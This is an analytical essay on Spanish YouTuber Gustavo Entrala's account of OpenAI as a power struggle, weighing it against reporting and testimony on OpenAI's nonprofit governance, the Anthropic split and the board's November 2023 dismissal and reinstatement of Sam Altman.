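# Gustavo Entrala on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the crisis of November 2023

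## Who Gustavo Entrala is and how OpenAI was governed

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the company's directors dismissed him. They said publicly that he had been "not consistently candid", as Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. Within five days they had agreed to take him back.

Gustavo Entrala is a Spanish consultant who explains technology on YouTube. He is among those who attribute the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI to Sam Altman's conduct and the distrust it caused, rather than to a dispute over how fast to build and sell powerful AI. In 2024 he told OpenAI's history as a struggle for power among a few rich and thin-skinned people, with Altman at the centre of its crises. OpenAI had an unusual legal form in which the board of a charity controlled a company that had taken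 billions of dollars of outside money, so the directors could dismiss Altman against the wishes of investors.

### From newspapers to the Vatican to YouTube

Entrala comes from Granada, lives in Madrid and trained as a journalist. He helped the business daily *Expansión* and the sports daily *Marca* go online, according to Escuelas Católicas' *Caro Gustavo Entrala*, a profile for a congress of Spain's Catholic schools. He then founded the digital agency 101 with Carlos García-Hoz. The agency built fan websites for pop stars such as Madonna and Alejandro Sanz.

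His best-known client was the Pope. In March 2009 Benedict XVI wrote to the world's bishops about the uproar after he lifted the excommunication of four traditionalist bishops, one of them a Holocaust denier. He conceded that the Vatican had communicated badly and could have used the internet to prevent the crisis. This prompted Entrala and García-Hoz to send a letter offering their services. Entrala told Crux (2017), a Catholic news site, that they had expected the relationship to end after one training seminar in Rome. It lasted until December 2016, and during that time the agency helped set up the Vatican's news portal and the papal Twitter account.

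He has since become a general adviser on technology and trends, and sits on the European advisory board of LLYC, a communications consultancy. According to LLYC's biography, *Gustavo Entrala*, he advises banks, technology firms and consumer brands, has worked for the Spanish government, writes a column for *Forbes* and runs a YouTube channel with over 350,000 subscribers. The biography is undated, so the channel may well be larger by now.

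None of these profiles mentions research in AI, a job at an AI company or investigative reporting on one. Entrala described himself to Crux as "an expert in marketing and technology", and that seems about right. He turns events uncovered mostly by English-language reporters into a story for Spanish speakers who don't follow the industry. He also sells talks, and the description under his OpenAI video opens with a link to book him as a speaker. A lively story with strong characters is good for that business. That doesn't make the story wrong, but it is a reason to check it against the work of people who interviewed the participants or read the documents.

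In the 2017 interview, Entrala also called Pope Francis the only authentic leader in the world at that time, because Francis had a simple message and lived by it. He was discussing the pope's brand in marketing terms, but the remark may show how he judges leaders in general. If he rates them by whether their conduct matches their words, he was likely to find Altman's candour more interesting than OpenAI's bylaws.

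### The video and the evidence for what is in it

The video is titled *La fascinante historia del Juego de Tronos de la IA* ("The fascinating story of AI's Game of Thrones"), a reference to the television series about noble families fighting for a crown. It has an introduction, five episodes and an epilogue that starts at 59:22.

The video's exact upload date is uncertain, but it was probably spring 2024. Entrala mentions the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company in early 2024. He also covers the move of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to Microsoft, which was announced in March 2024, so the video can't be older than that. It probably isn't much newer, because Entrala treats the dismissal of November 2023 as OpenAI's most recent crisis, which would have been odd after the much-publicised departures of safety staff in May 2024.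 He also wonders whether Apple has fallen asleep on AI, a question that fits the months before Apple presented its own AI features in June.

Two texts record Entrala's claims. The more reliable is his own description of the video, several paragraphs of Spanish in which he names the main characters and says what he thinks of them. The other is an English summary that software produced from the soundtrack for the website Video Highlight. It is useful for the order of events and for topics the description leaves out, but it contains obvious errors. It calls the investor Peter Thiel "Peter Till" and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton "Jof Hinton", and it gives Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, the title of chief operating officer. The software may also have blurred Entrala's claims or presented his guesses as facts. Direct quotations from him about OpenAI therefore come from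 the description, while accounts of what he says on camera paraphrase the summary.

### A charity with a company inside it

OpenAI's founders chose its legal form with some care because they thought that a business answerable to shareholders should not control artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of principles, defines the term a little differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2015 Altman, Musk and the engineer Greg Brockman worried that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would build AGI first.

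Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, reproduces a 2015 message in which Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". From the start, he wanted the technology to belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit and the people who worked on it to receive "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded.

A nonprofit of this type has no shareholders, so investors could not vote out OpenAI's directors. The directors had a fiduciary duty to the purpose written into OpenAI's founding documents, meaning they were legally obliged to put that purpose ahead of their own interests. The purpose was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", not to serve "the private gain of any person". The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated, and of California, where it held its assets, could take the directors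 to court for betraying it.

Not for Private Gain reports that OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, which is a lot for a charity but very little for training the largest AI systems. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first. It therefore created a new company under the charity, the capped-profit subsidiary.

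Legally, the new company was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits but don't run anything. The charity became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. The investors and employees all signed papers accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the top. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain quotes the later operating agreement, which likewise gives the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

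OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would go to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

A hundredfold return is a very generous limit, though. The cap would take nothing from investors or employees until the company had grown enormously, so they had much the same reason to want fast growth as at any other startup. The cap affected who would get the money if OpenAI succeeded on a historic scale, but it did little to slow the company down before then.

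That job fell to the nonprofit's board, which controlled the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive. In March 2019 the board had eight members. Three worked at OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever), and five did not, among them Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The membership had changed by November 2023. Two rules were meant to keep financial interests from influencing the directors' judgement. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, for example over payouts.

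Altman presented this arrangement as a strength in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, which the letter Not for Private Gain quotes at length. He said that the charity fully controlled the subsidiary, that each director had to act for the mission, and that most directors were independent. "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors," he said. He added that OpenAI had reserved any AGI for the charity to govern. The letter's signatories were campaigning against a later plan to end the charity's control, so they had a motive to make the old safeguards look strong. But on the main points they quote OpenAI's documents and its chief executive, and the 2019 announcement supports them.

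Microsoft, the largest investor, accepted these terms. It invested $1 billion at first, and more than $13 billion in total by 2024, in return for a capped share of future profits. It got no seat on the charity's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, and so had no formal say in how the directors used their power. This structure was still in place in November 2023. OpenAI replaced it in October 2025, according to its *Our structure*, by turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

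### What the board could do, and what it could not

A hypothetical case shows how far the directors' legal power went. Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that should bring in $2 billion in its first year. Late in testing, researchers find that it gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, and they need twelve months to fix it. The chief executive wants to release the model anyway. Investors agree with him because a competitor is close behind, and so do most of the staff, who hope to sell some of their stakes in the company at a good price. The directors could still legally vote to wait, and they could dismiss the chief executive if he started preparing the launch regardless.

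All of this would be lawful as long as the directors acted in good faith and with reasonable care. The directors of an ordinary company may also delay a dangerous product, but they would normally defend the delay as good for shareholders in the long run, because it avoids lawsuits or protects the brand. OpenAI's directors could have held the model back even if they were certain that investors would lose everything, and the investors had signed a document acknowledging this.

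Suppose that nearly all the employees announce that they will resign unless the chief executive returns, and that the largest investor offers to hire them. The directors still have the same legal control over the company, its contracts and its software. But the company is about to lose nearly all its staff, and new investors will be reluctant to pay to rebuild it.

Worse, the directors' duty to the mission no longer clearly requires them to stand firm. If the engineers left, they would build the same kind of model at the investor's offices, under directors who answer to shareholders. A conscientious director could decide that giving in is safer for humanity, so the threat to leave works even on people who don't care about profit.

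The second half of this example is close to what happened. Overnight from Sunday 19 to Monday 20 November 2023, about 90% of OpenAI's roughly 780 employees signed a letter pledging to follow Altman to Microsoft if the board did not reinstate him, according to *A reviravolta que fez surgir a nova OpenAI* (2023), from the Brazilian business school Insper. By the next day, at least 725 of about 770 employees, or 94%, had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

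The 2019 design barred directors with a financial stake from voting on decisions where that stake could conflict with the mission. It had no comparable protection against employees with a financial stake, although OpenAI had created the subsidiary partly to offer them "startup-like equity". Employees had no vote on the board's decisions, but they could leave, and that can matter more than a vote in a company whose value lies mostly in what its staff know how to do. Money need not have been their main motive. Loyalty to Altman, anger at a badly explained decision and fear for the company's survival would all have pushed them the same way, and the purple box in their contracts had no bearing on any of these motives.

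## Entrala's account of OpenAI as a struggle for power

Entrala is interested in a small group of people who all want to build AGI first, and in what happens when they stop trusting one another. He shows little interest in OpenAI's legal form. His description of the video never mentions the charity or its board, and the Video Highlight summary mentions a "commercial subsidiary" only in passing.

### Five episodes and an epilogue

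The first two episodes take place before OpenAI exists. In "The AIs will follow us to Mars", Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wins over the investor Peter Thiel by talking about chess and gets the money to start DeepMind. He later warns Musk that intelligent machines could pursue human colonists to Mars. In "The war for talent", the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton auctions himself and two students to technology companies, and Google buys DeepMind for $650 million.

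*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, tells these stories in much the same order. Entrala probably took a good deal from it. It is a good source, but this means it can't count as independent confirmation of the video.

OpenAI appears in the third episode, "The red birthday", a play on the red wedding, a massacre in *Game of Thrones*. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk celebrated his 44th birthday in California's Napa Valley in July 2015. Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, told him that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman, who ran the start-up incubator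 Y Combinator, and they founded OpenAI before the end of the year.

This quarrel helps to explain why Musk joined OpenAI, but Entrala oversimplifies when he writes that OpenAI arose from it. OpenAI might well have existed without it. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, which makes it an unlikely trigger. Even if it happened in 2015, Musk had another grievance, because Google's purchase of DeepMind had pushed him out of a company he had invested in. Altman and Brockman also had their own fears about Google.

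Entrala says Musk's involvement attracted researchers, most importantly Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's auction, who left Google for OpenAI in 2015. Entrala treats the hire as the start of hostilities between OpenAI and DeepMind.

The fourth episode, "The first schism", is mainly about money. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk tried in late 2017 to take control of OpenAI and combine it with his car company Tesla, and he quit when Altman and others resisted. OpenAI suddenly needed new funding. Altman met Satya Nadella at a conference, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. Some staff opposed this dependence on Microsoft, and Entrala links their discontent to the departures that led to Anthropic's founding. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

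By the fifth episode, "The genie out of the bottle", OpenAI has well-funded rivals. Entrala says that pressure from them led the company to release ChatGPT, as a research demonstration, and that its popularity surprised the company. An email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, makes the claim about pressure more believable. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. In the passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman proposes giving away a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "before Stability or someone else does". He adds that this would make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email concerns a different product, so it doesn't establish why OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it shows that Altman was timing releases with competitors in mind.

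The episode ends with the November 2023 crisis, which Entrala thinks could have destroyed OpenAI. In the epilogue, "The new order", he describes Microsoft finding other AI partners and discusses the prospects of Apple, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia.

### The split that produced Anthropic

Entrala calls the Anthropic split a "crisis of trust", and it supports his account better than any other episode in the video. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, led the work on GPT-3. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and then left. This was about three years before the directors removed Altman. Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, as Fortune (2023) reported.

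Metz and colleagues say that Amodei was unhappy because the Microsoft deal was taking OpenAI in a commercial direction. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei calls it false that his group left over the deal or over commercialisation, and points out that he helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He says the question was how to do these things cautiously and honestly. He was blunter in the interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, where he said that it can't work to serve a leader "who's not an honest person". In June 2026 he gave Bloomberg both reasons, saying that there is no point arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as Business Today (2026) reported.

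The details came out in September 2026, when the journalist Kevin Roose published a long article in *The Atlantic* after interviewing more than 150 people. According to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese report on the article, Amodei thought Altman was a two-faced manipulator and kept a record of occasions when he felt misled. During private testing of GPT-3, for example, he asked Altman for the list of approved customers. Altman sent one, and Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned.

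Another complaint concerned a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. The most likely way to keep that promise was to let the other project acquire OpenAI, so Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft could not veto an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree, and Amodei counted this among the times he had been misled. The dispute was about both safety and Altman's honesty.

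Amodei distrusted others besides Altman. By the same account, his disillusionment went back to 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever devised a plan to auction rights to OpenAI's future AGI among governments, including the United States and other major powers. Amodei warned them in writing that the plan would worsen an arms race. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

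Amodei can't have been an easy colleague either. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article from the news site The Information, describes how he made much of his team's code and many of its internal chat channels private while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research. Before GPT-3's training had begun, his safety team worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion by months. To Altman, this may have looked like a faction holding up money the company badly needed.

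The two sides called their separation talks "The Divorce", according to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another Chinese report on Roose's article. They negotiated how many employees Amodei could take, how long each side would refrain from poaching the other's staff, and whether they could criticise each other in public. Seven people announced their departure at a meeting in December 2020, and OpenAI cut off their email before it ended.

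### Altman as Littlefinger

AGI could change everyone's work, and Entrala thinks that a handful of people with "infinite ego" are deciding how it arrives. A quarrel between two executives would matter less in an older industry, where thousands of other people could do the same work. Around 2012, so few people could do this work in AI that the bidding for Hinton and his two students reached $44 million, and the end of one friendship could redirect a good part of the field.

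Entrala also notices that all the competitors see themselves as humanity's best defence against a dystopian future. People who believe this about themselves have reason to distrust every partner, since a partner who gained control could ruin everything. He concludes that their alliances drift into "distrust, rupture and eternal enmity". Altman similarly told the New York Times that "there is disagreement, mistrust, egos", and that people who nearly agree have the fiercest disagreements.

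Altman spreads the blame around in his version, while Entrala puts much of it on Altman, whom he calls the "Littlefinger" of the story. Littlefinger is the nickname of Petyr Baelish, a minor nobleman in *Game of Thrones* who rises by setting great families against each other while letting each believe he is on its side. The comparison fits some of Entrala's account, in which Altman makes his way through Silicon Valley by intelligence and networking and has dealings with Musk, Gates and Nadella.

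The comparison with Littlefinger also implies that Altman wants chaos because he can gain power from it, an accusation Entrala does not support. The trouble around Altman could equally be a side effect of raising money very fast, or of telling different people what they wanted to hear, and neither requires a plan to divide anyone. Entrala writes that Altman is "present in all the plots", but in Entrala's own video Altman plays no part in the founding of DeepMind, the Hinton auction or the quarrel between Musk and Page.

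Entrala writes that "some describe" ("algunos califican") Altman's behaviour as manipulative, without naming them. In the same sentence he says in his own voice that this behaviour has caused instability and division in the industry. He has already called Altman Littlefinger by then, so viewers hear the accusation of manipulation while Entrala avoids vouching for it. Amodei can now be counted among the "some" because of Roose's article, but he runs a competing company and is hardly neutral.

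The fan site Wiki of Thrones cast the same events differently. It made Altman Jon Snow, the betrayed hero who proves to be the true king, and made Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman and then said he regretted it, Littlefinger.

### What the argument needs

Entrala tells a story and never sets out a formal argument, but he can be read as arguing that people who work closely with Altman keep breaking with him because of his conduct, and that his conduct therefore explains why OpenAI keeps falling into crisis. The main rival to this trust reading of OpenAI's history is the safety reading, in which the dispute over speed explains the crises.

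The breaks count as evidence only if they were breaks with Altman in particular. Amodei's departure was one, and so was the dismissal of November 2023, since the directors believed, according to Metz and colleagues, that they could no longer trust Altman. Musk's exit is a poor example because, by their account, he left after failing to take over the company, and Altman was one of several people who stopped him.

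In Entrala's own telling, breaks like those at OpenAI are also common elsewhere in the industry. Musk falls out with Page, Suleyman leaves Google to start a rival, and Hinton distances himself from Google, all without Altman's involvement. Entrala therefore has less need of a Littlefinger to explain the quarrels at OpenAI.

If Altman's conduct were the common cause of these splits, a more candid chief executive under the same pressures would have kept these people together. That is doubtful, because most of the early conflicts were about how to pay for computing. Musk wanted OpenAI to rely on Tesla's supercomputers, Brockman and Sutskever thought of selling rights to governments, and Altman went to Microsoft. Any chief executive would have had to get billions from somewhere and disappoint people who had joined a charity. MIT Technology Review, in a review of two later books on OpenAI, describes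 a company that began with safety ideals and became more interested in winning, and remarks that this has happened many times before in Big Tech.

The cost of computing could explain why Amodei disagreed with Altman about Microsoft, but not why he believed that Altman had hidden a customer list from him. That complaint resembles the board's later statement that Altman was "not consistently candid". Two groups with different jobs made these accusations about three years apart, which is the best evidence in the story for the trust reading.

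Distrust also cannot explain instability unless the people who feel it can damage the company. Anthropic's founders took a great deal of expertise with them when they left OpenAI, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT within two years. In 2023 distrust nearly destroyed the company because the directors had the power to act on it and the employees had the power to respond. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, the same distrust would probably have led to little more than some resignations.

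Because Entrala tells the story as a struggle for power, the dismissal looks like a coup. Metz and colleagues write of "rebel board members", but Altman answered to the board, and its duty to the mission could require it to act regardless of how the directors felt about him. Entrala covers the price of chips and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, but he treats them as background to a conflict between personalities.

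### Gates's house, the 49% and Microsoft's trust

Three of Entrala's claims can be checked against better sources, and all three are at least partly wrong. In his description, he promises to show how the idea of ChatGPT was born in Bill Gates's house. Gates gives a different account in *The Age of AI has Begun*. He had been meeting people from OpenAI since 2016, and in 2022 he challenged them to build an AI that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a university-level test for American high-school students. GeekWire noted that the AI was not to be trained on the exam's questions. Gates expected the task to take two or three years. In a passage that Zee News quotes, he says that a few months later he watched OpenAI's model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and write outstanding answers to six open-ended ones.

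Gates dates the demonstration to September 2022, while Metz and colleagues place it on 24 August at Gates's mansion outside Seattle. OpenAI brought a working system, GPT-4. Entrala mentions failed experiments with chatbots before Microsoft invested in 2019, so the idea of a chatbot was already years old at the time of the demonstration. The evening convinced Gates that he had seen the most important advance since the graphical user interface. Nadella was also there, and by October Microsoft was adding the technology to its products.

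The claim that Microsoft came to hold up to 49% of OpenAI's commercial subsidiary appears only in the error-prone Video Highlight summary. It is wrong about ownership, because Microsoft owned no shares. Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder*, reported that Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion in exchange for almost half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a cap.

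The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI's own website called Microsoft a "minority owner" until December 2023. It then changed the wording to "minority economic interest", according to OODA Loop's *How Microsoft's multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*. British competition officials had just begun looking into the partnership, so both companies had a motive to play down Microsoft's influence. But in November 2023 the board gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice that it was dismissing Altman, which is consistent with Microsoft holding no equity.

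Entrala also writes of Altman that OpenAI's main partner, Microsoft, "doesn't trust him either". In the video he describes Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French AI company, and its hiring of Suleyman from Inflection AI, the start-up Suleyman founded after leaving Google. These are weak evidence of distrust in Altman. A company that had invested $13 billion in one supplier, and had just seen it almost collapse in five days, would look for alternatives even if it trusted the chief executive completely. Bass and Nylen point out that Microsoft had wanted from the start to reassure investors and customers that it did not rely too heavily on one partner.

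Microsoft did want to watch OpenAI more closely after the crisis, and it obtained a non-voting observer seat on the board. Yet Nadella had helped force the directors to take Altman back, and at one point Microsoft said it would hire him to run a new AI unit, which it probably would not have done if it distrusted him. Its conduct suggests that it was worried about OpenAI's stability, and perhaps about a board that could dismiss the chief executive without warning.

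## Why the board dismissed Altman and why he returned

Entrala does not seem to have made a separate video about the November 2023 crisis. He covers it near the end of his 2024 video and in one sentence of his written description, which Video Highlight reproduces. He presents it as another crisis of trust around Altman and says that it could have led to the "complete destruction" of OpenAI. He probably wrote this before any of the four directors who dismissed Altman had explained their decision in detail. Two of them have since testified under oath, so his interpretation can now be checked against far better evidence than he had.

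### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The four who removed Altman were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre for security and technology. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman not consistently candid with the board, which had made the directors' job harder, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the board said it expected a "seamless transition".

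The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, though they wanted him to stay on as an executive. He learned of this on a video call and resigned immediately, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers left the same day: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated AI risks; and Szymon Sidor.

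At first Altman thought of starting another company. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway urged him to fight for his old job, according to Fortune (2025). By Saturday morning he and his allies were at his house designing a backup company called "Phoenix", according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the programme notes for a 2026 podcast interview. On Sunday investors were pressing the board to take him back, and Altman believed it would. The directors then replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

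News broke on Monday 20 November that Altman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employees decry CEO's ouster* (2023). Microsoft was also ready to hire Brockman and other OpenAI staff. By that morning, the employees' letter threatening to leave was circulating. Murati's name came first and Sutskever's soon after, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, now wrote that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions". By Tuesday, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed the letter.

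The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat at that point. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

### What the directors held against Altman

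Toner was the first director to give a detailed public explanation. In a May 2024 interview, she said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Two years later, she testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board had dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight, rather than any single cause (Fortune, 2026).

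She saw firsthand what Altman told the directors and what he left out. She also has a stake in defending his dismissal, which led to her losing her board seat, and she had been in conflict with him shortly before it. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. Altman and Sutskever discussed asking her to leave the board, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea.

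The complaint that Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT's release is less damning than it sounds, because he may have thought the release was minor. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman says the company saw ChatGPT as a low-key trial to prepare its systems for GPT-4. He says OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test it, and he had not expected it to become popular.

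*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives more serious examples. According to that account, Altman misinformed the board in winter 2022 about which approvals a joint safety board had given. The directors were also troubled by his role in OpenAI's start-up fund.

Sutskever made the longest case against Altman, in a 52-page memo he sent to the three independent directors before the dismissal. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his questioning by Musk's lawyers on 1 October 2025, the directors asked him for supporting screenshots after he raised his concerns with them, and most or all of those he used came from Murati. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because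 he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever wrote in it, for instance, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but also that he had learned no facts that changed his view.

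Some of the examples don't amount to lying either. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, because he thought the demand was unfair and Altman should have refused it outright. The example Sutskever knew best was that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki was apparently less bothered by this, since he resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal.

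At the 2026 trial, Sutskever confirmed that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year and had discussed removing him with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He has run a competing company since leaving OpenAI in 2024, which gives him a reason to criticise it, but when he gave his deposition he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. On balance, he had more to lose than to gain by repeating the accusation.

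Murati's testimony makes the memo more credible. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that she testified on video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. So the main source of the second-hand material stood by the gist of it, even though she had been the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. But her testimony can't independently confirm the stories Sutskever got from her.

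Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026 drew on memos by Sutskever and Amodei. The reporters called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The reporters did not witness the events. Both memo writers now run competitors of OpenAI, but they wrote down their complaints while they still worked there.

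### Whether the dispute was really about safety

The evidence that the board dismissed Altman over safety is stronger than OpenAI's later statements suggest. The directors' duty was to the mission, and some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety checks. One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's views on the deployment safety board, OpenAI's internal review body, in connection with the model GPT-4 Turbo. The colleague was Jason Kwon. According to Republic World, Sutskever testified at the trial that behaviour like Altman's did not help with any "grand goal", including building AGI safely.

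The directors' behaviour that weekend also suggests that they cared more about the mission than about the company. Sutskever said in the deposition that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. On Saturday or Sunday the board also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

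But both episodes came after the dismissal, so they are better evidence of what the directors valued than of why they acted. If the board had dismissed Altman for moving too fast, it would probably have wanted a successor who would slow down. Instead it appointed Murati, who already ran research and products under him. Shear, who had argued for slower AI development, said publicly when he took over that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

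The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion. A special committee of the new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal, and it examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust and rules out concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development as causes. OpenAI had an interest in this finding, because customers and regulators would worry more about an unsafe product than about a boardroom quarrel. OODA Loop (2024) also noted that OpenAI never published the full report. But Toner, who has no reason to help OpenAI, gives much the same explanation.

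The summary also rules out concerns about OpenAI's statements to "investors, customers, or business partners". The old board had never publicly accused Altman of misleading any of these groups. It had complained about what he told the directors, who are not on the list.

The directors dismissed Altman because of his conduct as they saw it, and their concern about safety helps to explain why they took it so seriously. The board of an accounting software company might have tolerated a chief executive who told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's directors expected to oversee AGI, and they could not do that if they had to check everything he said about safety reviews. This would have been a problem even if they had agreed with him about how fast to develop AI.

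### The Q* report

On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board, before it dismissed Altman, about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some staff connected the warning with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a model that could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described the letter as one grievance among many. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

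There was some reason to take the idea seriously. Language models of the time were unreliable at mathematics, and a method that taught them to reason step by step could have carried over to science and programming. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was leading its research on how to control AI smarter than people, so he would have understood such a result early. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit that he had recently been in the room for a major advance. Musk wrote that "something scared" Sutskever (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*), but Musk was no longer at OpenAI and had just founded a competitor.

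Sutskever's testimony suggests that Q* had very little to do with the dismissal. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a discovery in the autumn of 2023 cannot have given him the idea. He said the timing depended on the board. He had been waiting until most of its members were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which finally happened after a series of departures. Researchers may well have worried about Q*, but there is no good evidence that their worry led to the dismissal.

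### A badly prepared dismissal

Altman's allies blamed the board. On the weekend of the dismissal, Brockman said that he and Altman were shocked and saddened by the board's actions (O'Brien, 2023). Much of the later evidence supports this criticism, and the phrase "deliberative review process" overstated how carefully the board had acted. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. The memo included suggestions of people to interview, but Sutskever did not recall discussing such interviews with the directors.

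The board had some reason to hurry. Altman had been discussing Toner's removal, and without her the majority against him might have disappeared. Telling him about the accusations in advance could have had the same result. But this doesn't explain why the directors were so unprepared for the reaction. Sutskever had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way". The interim chief executive the board chose had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but three days later she was the first signatory of the letter against the board. The board also gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done, so they had to decide whether to support a chief executive they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him.

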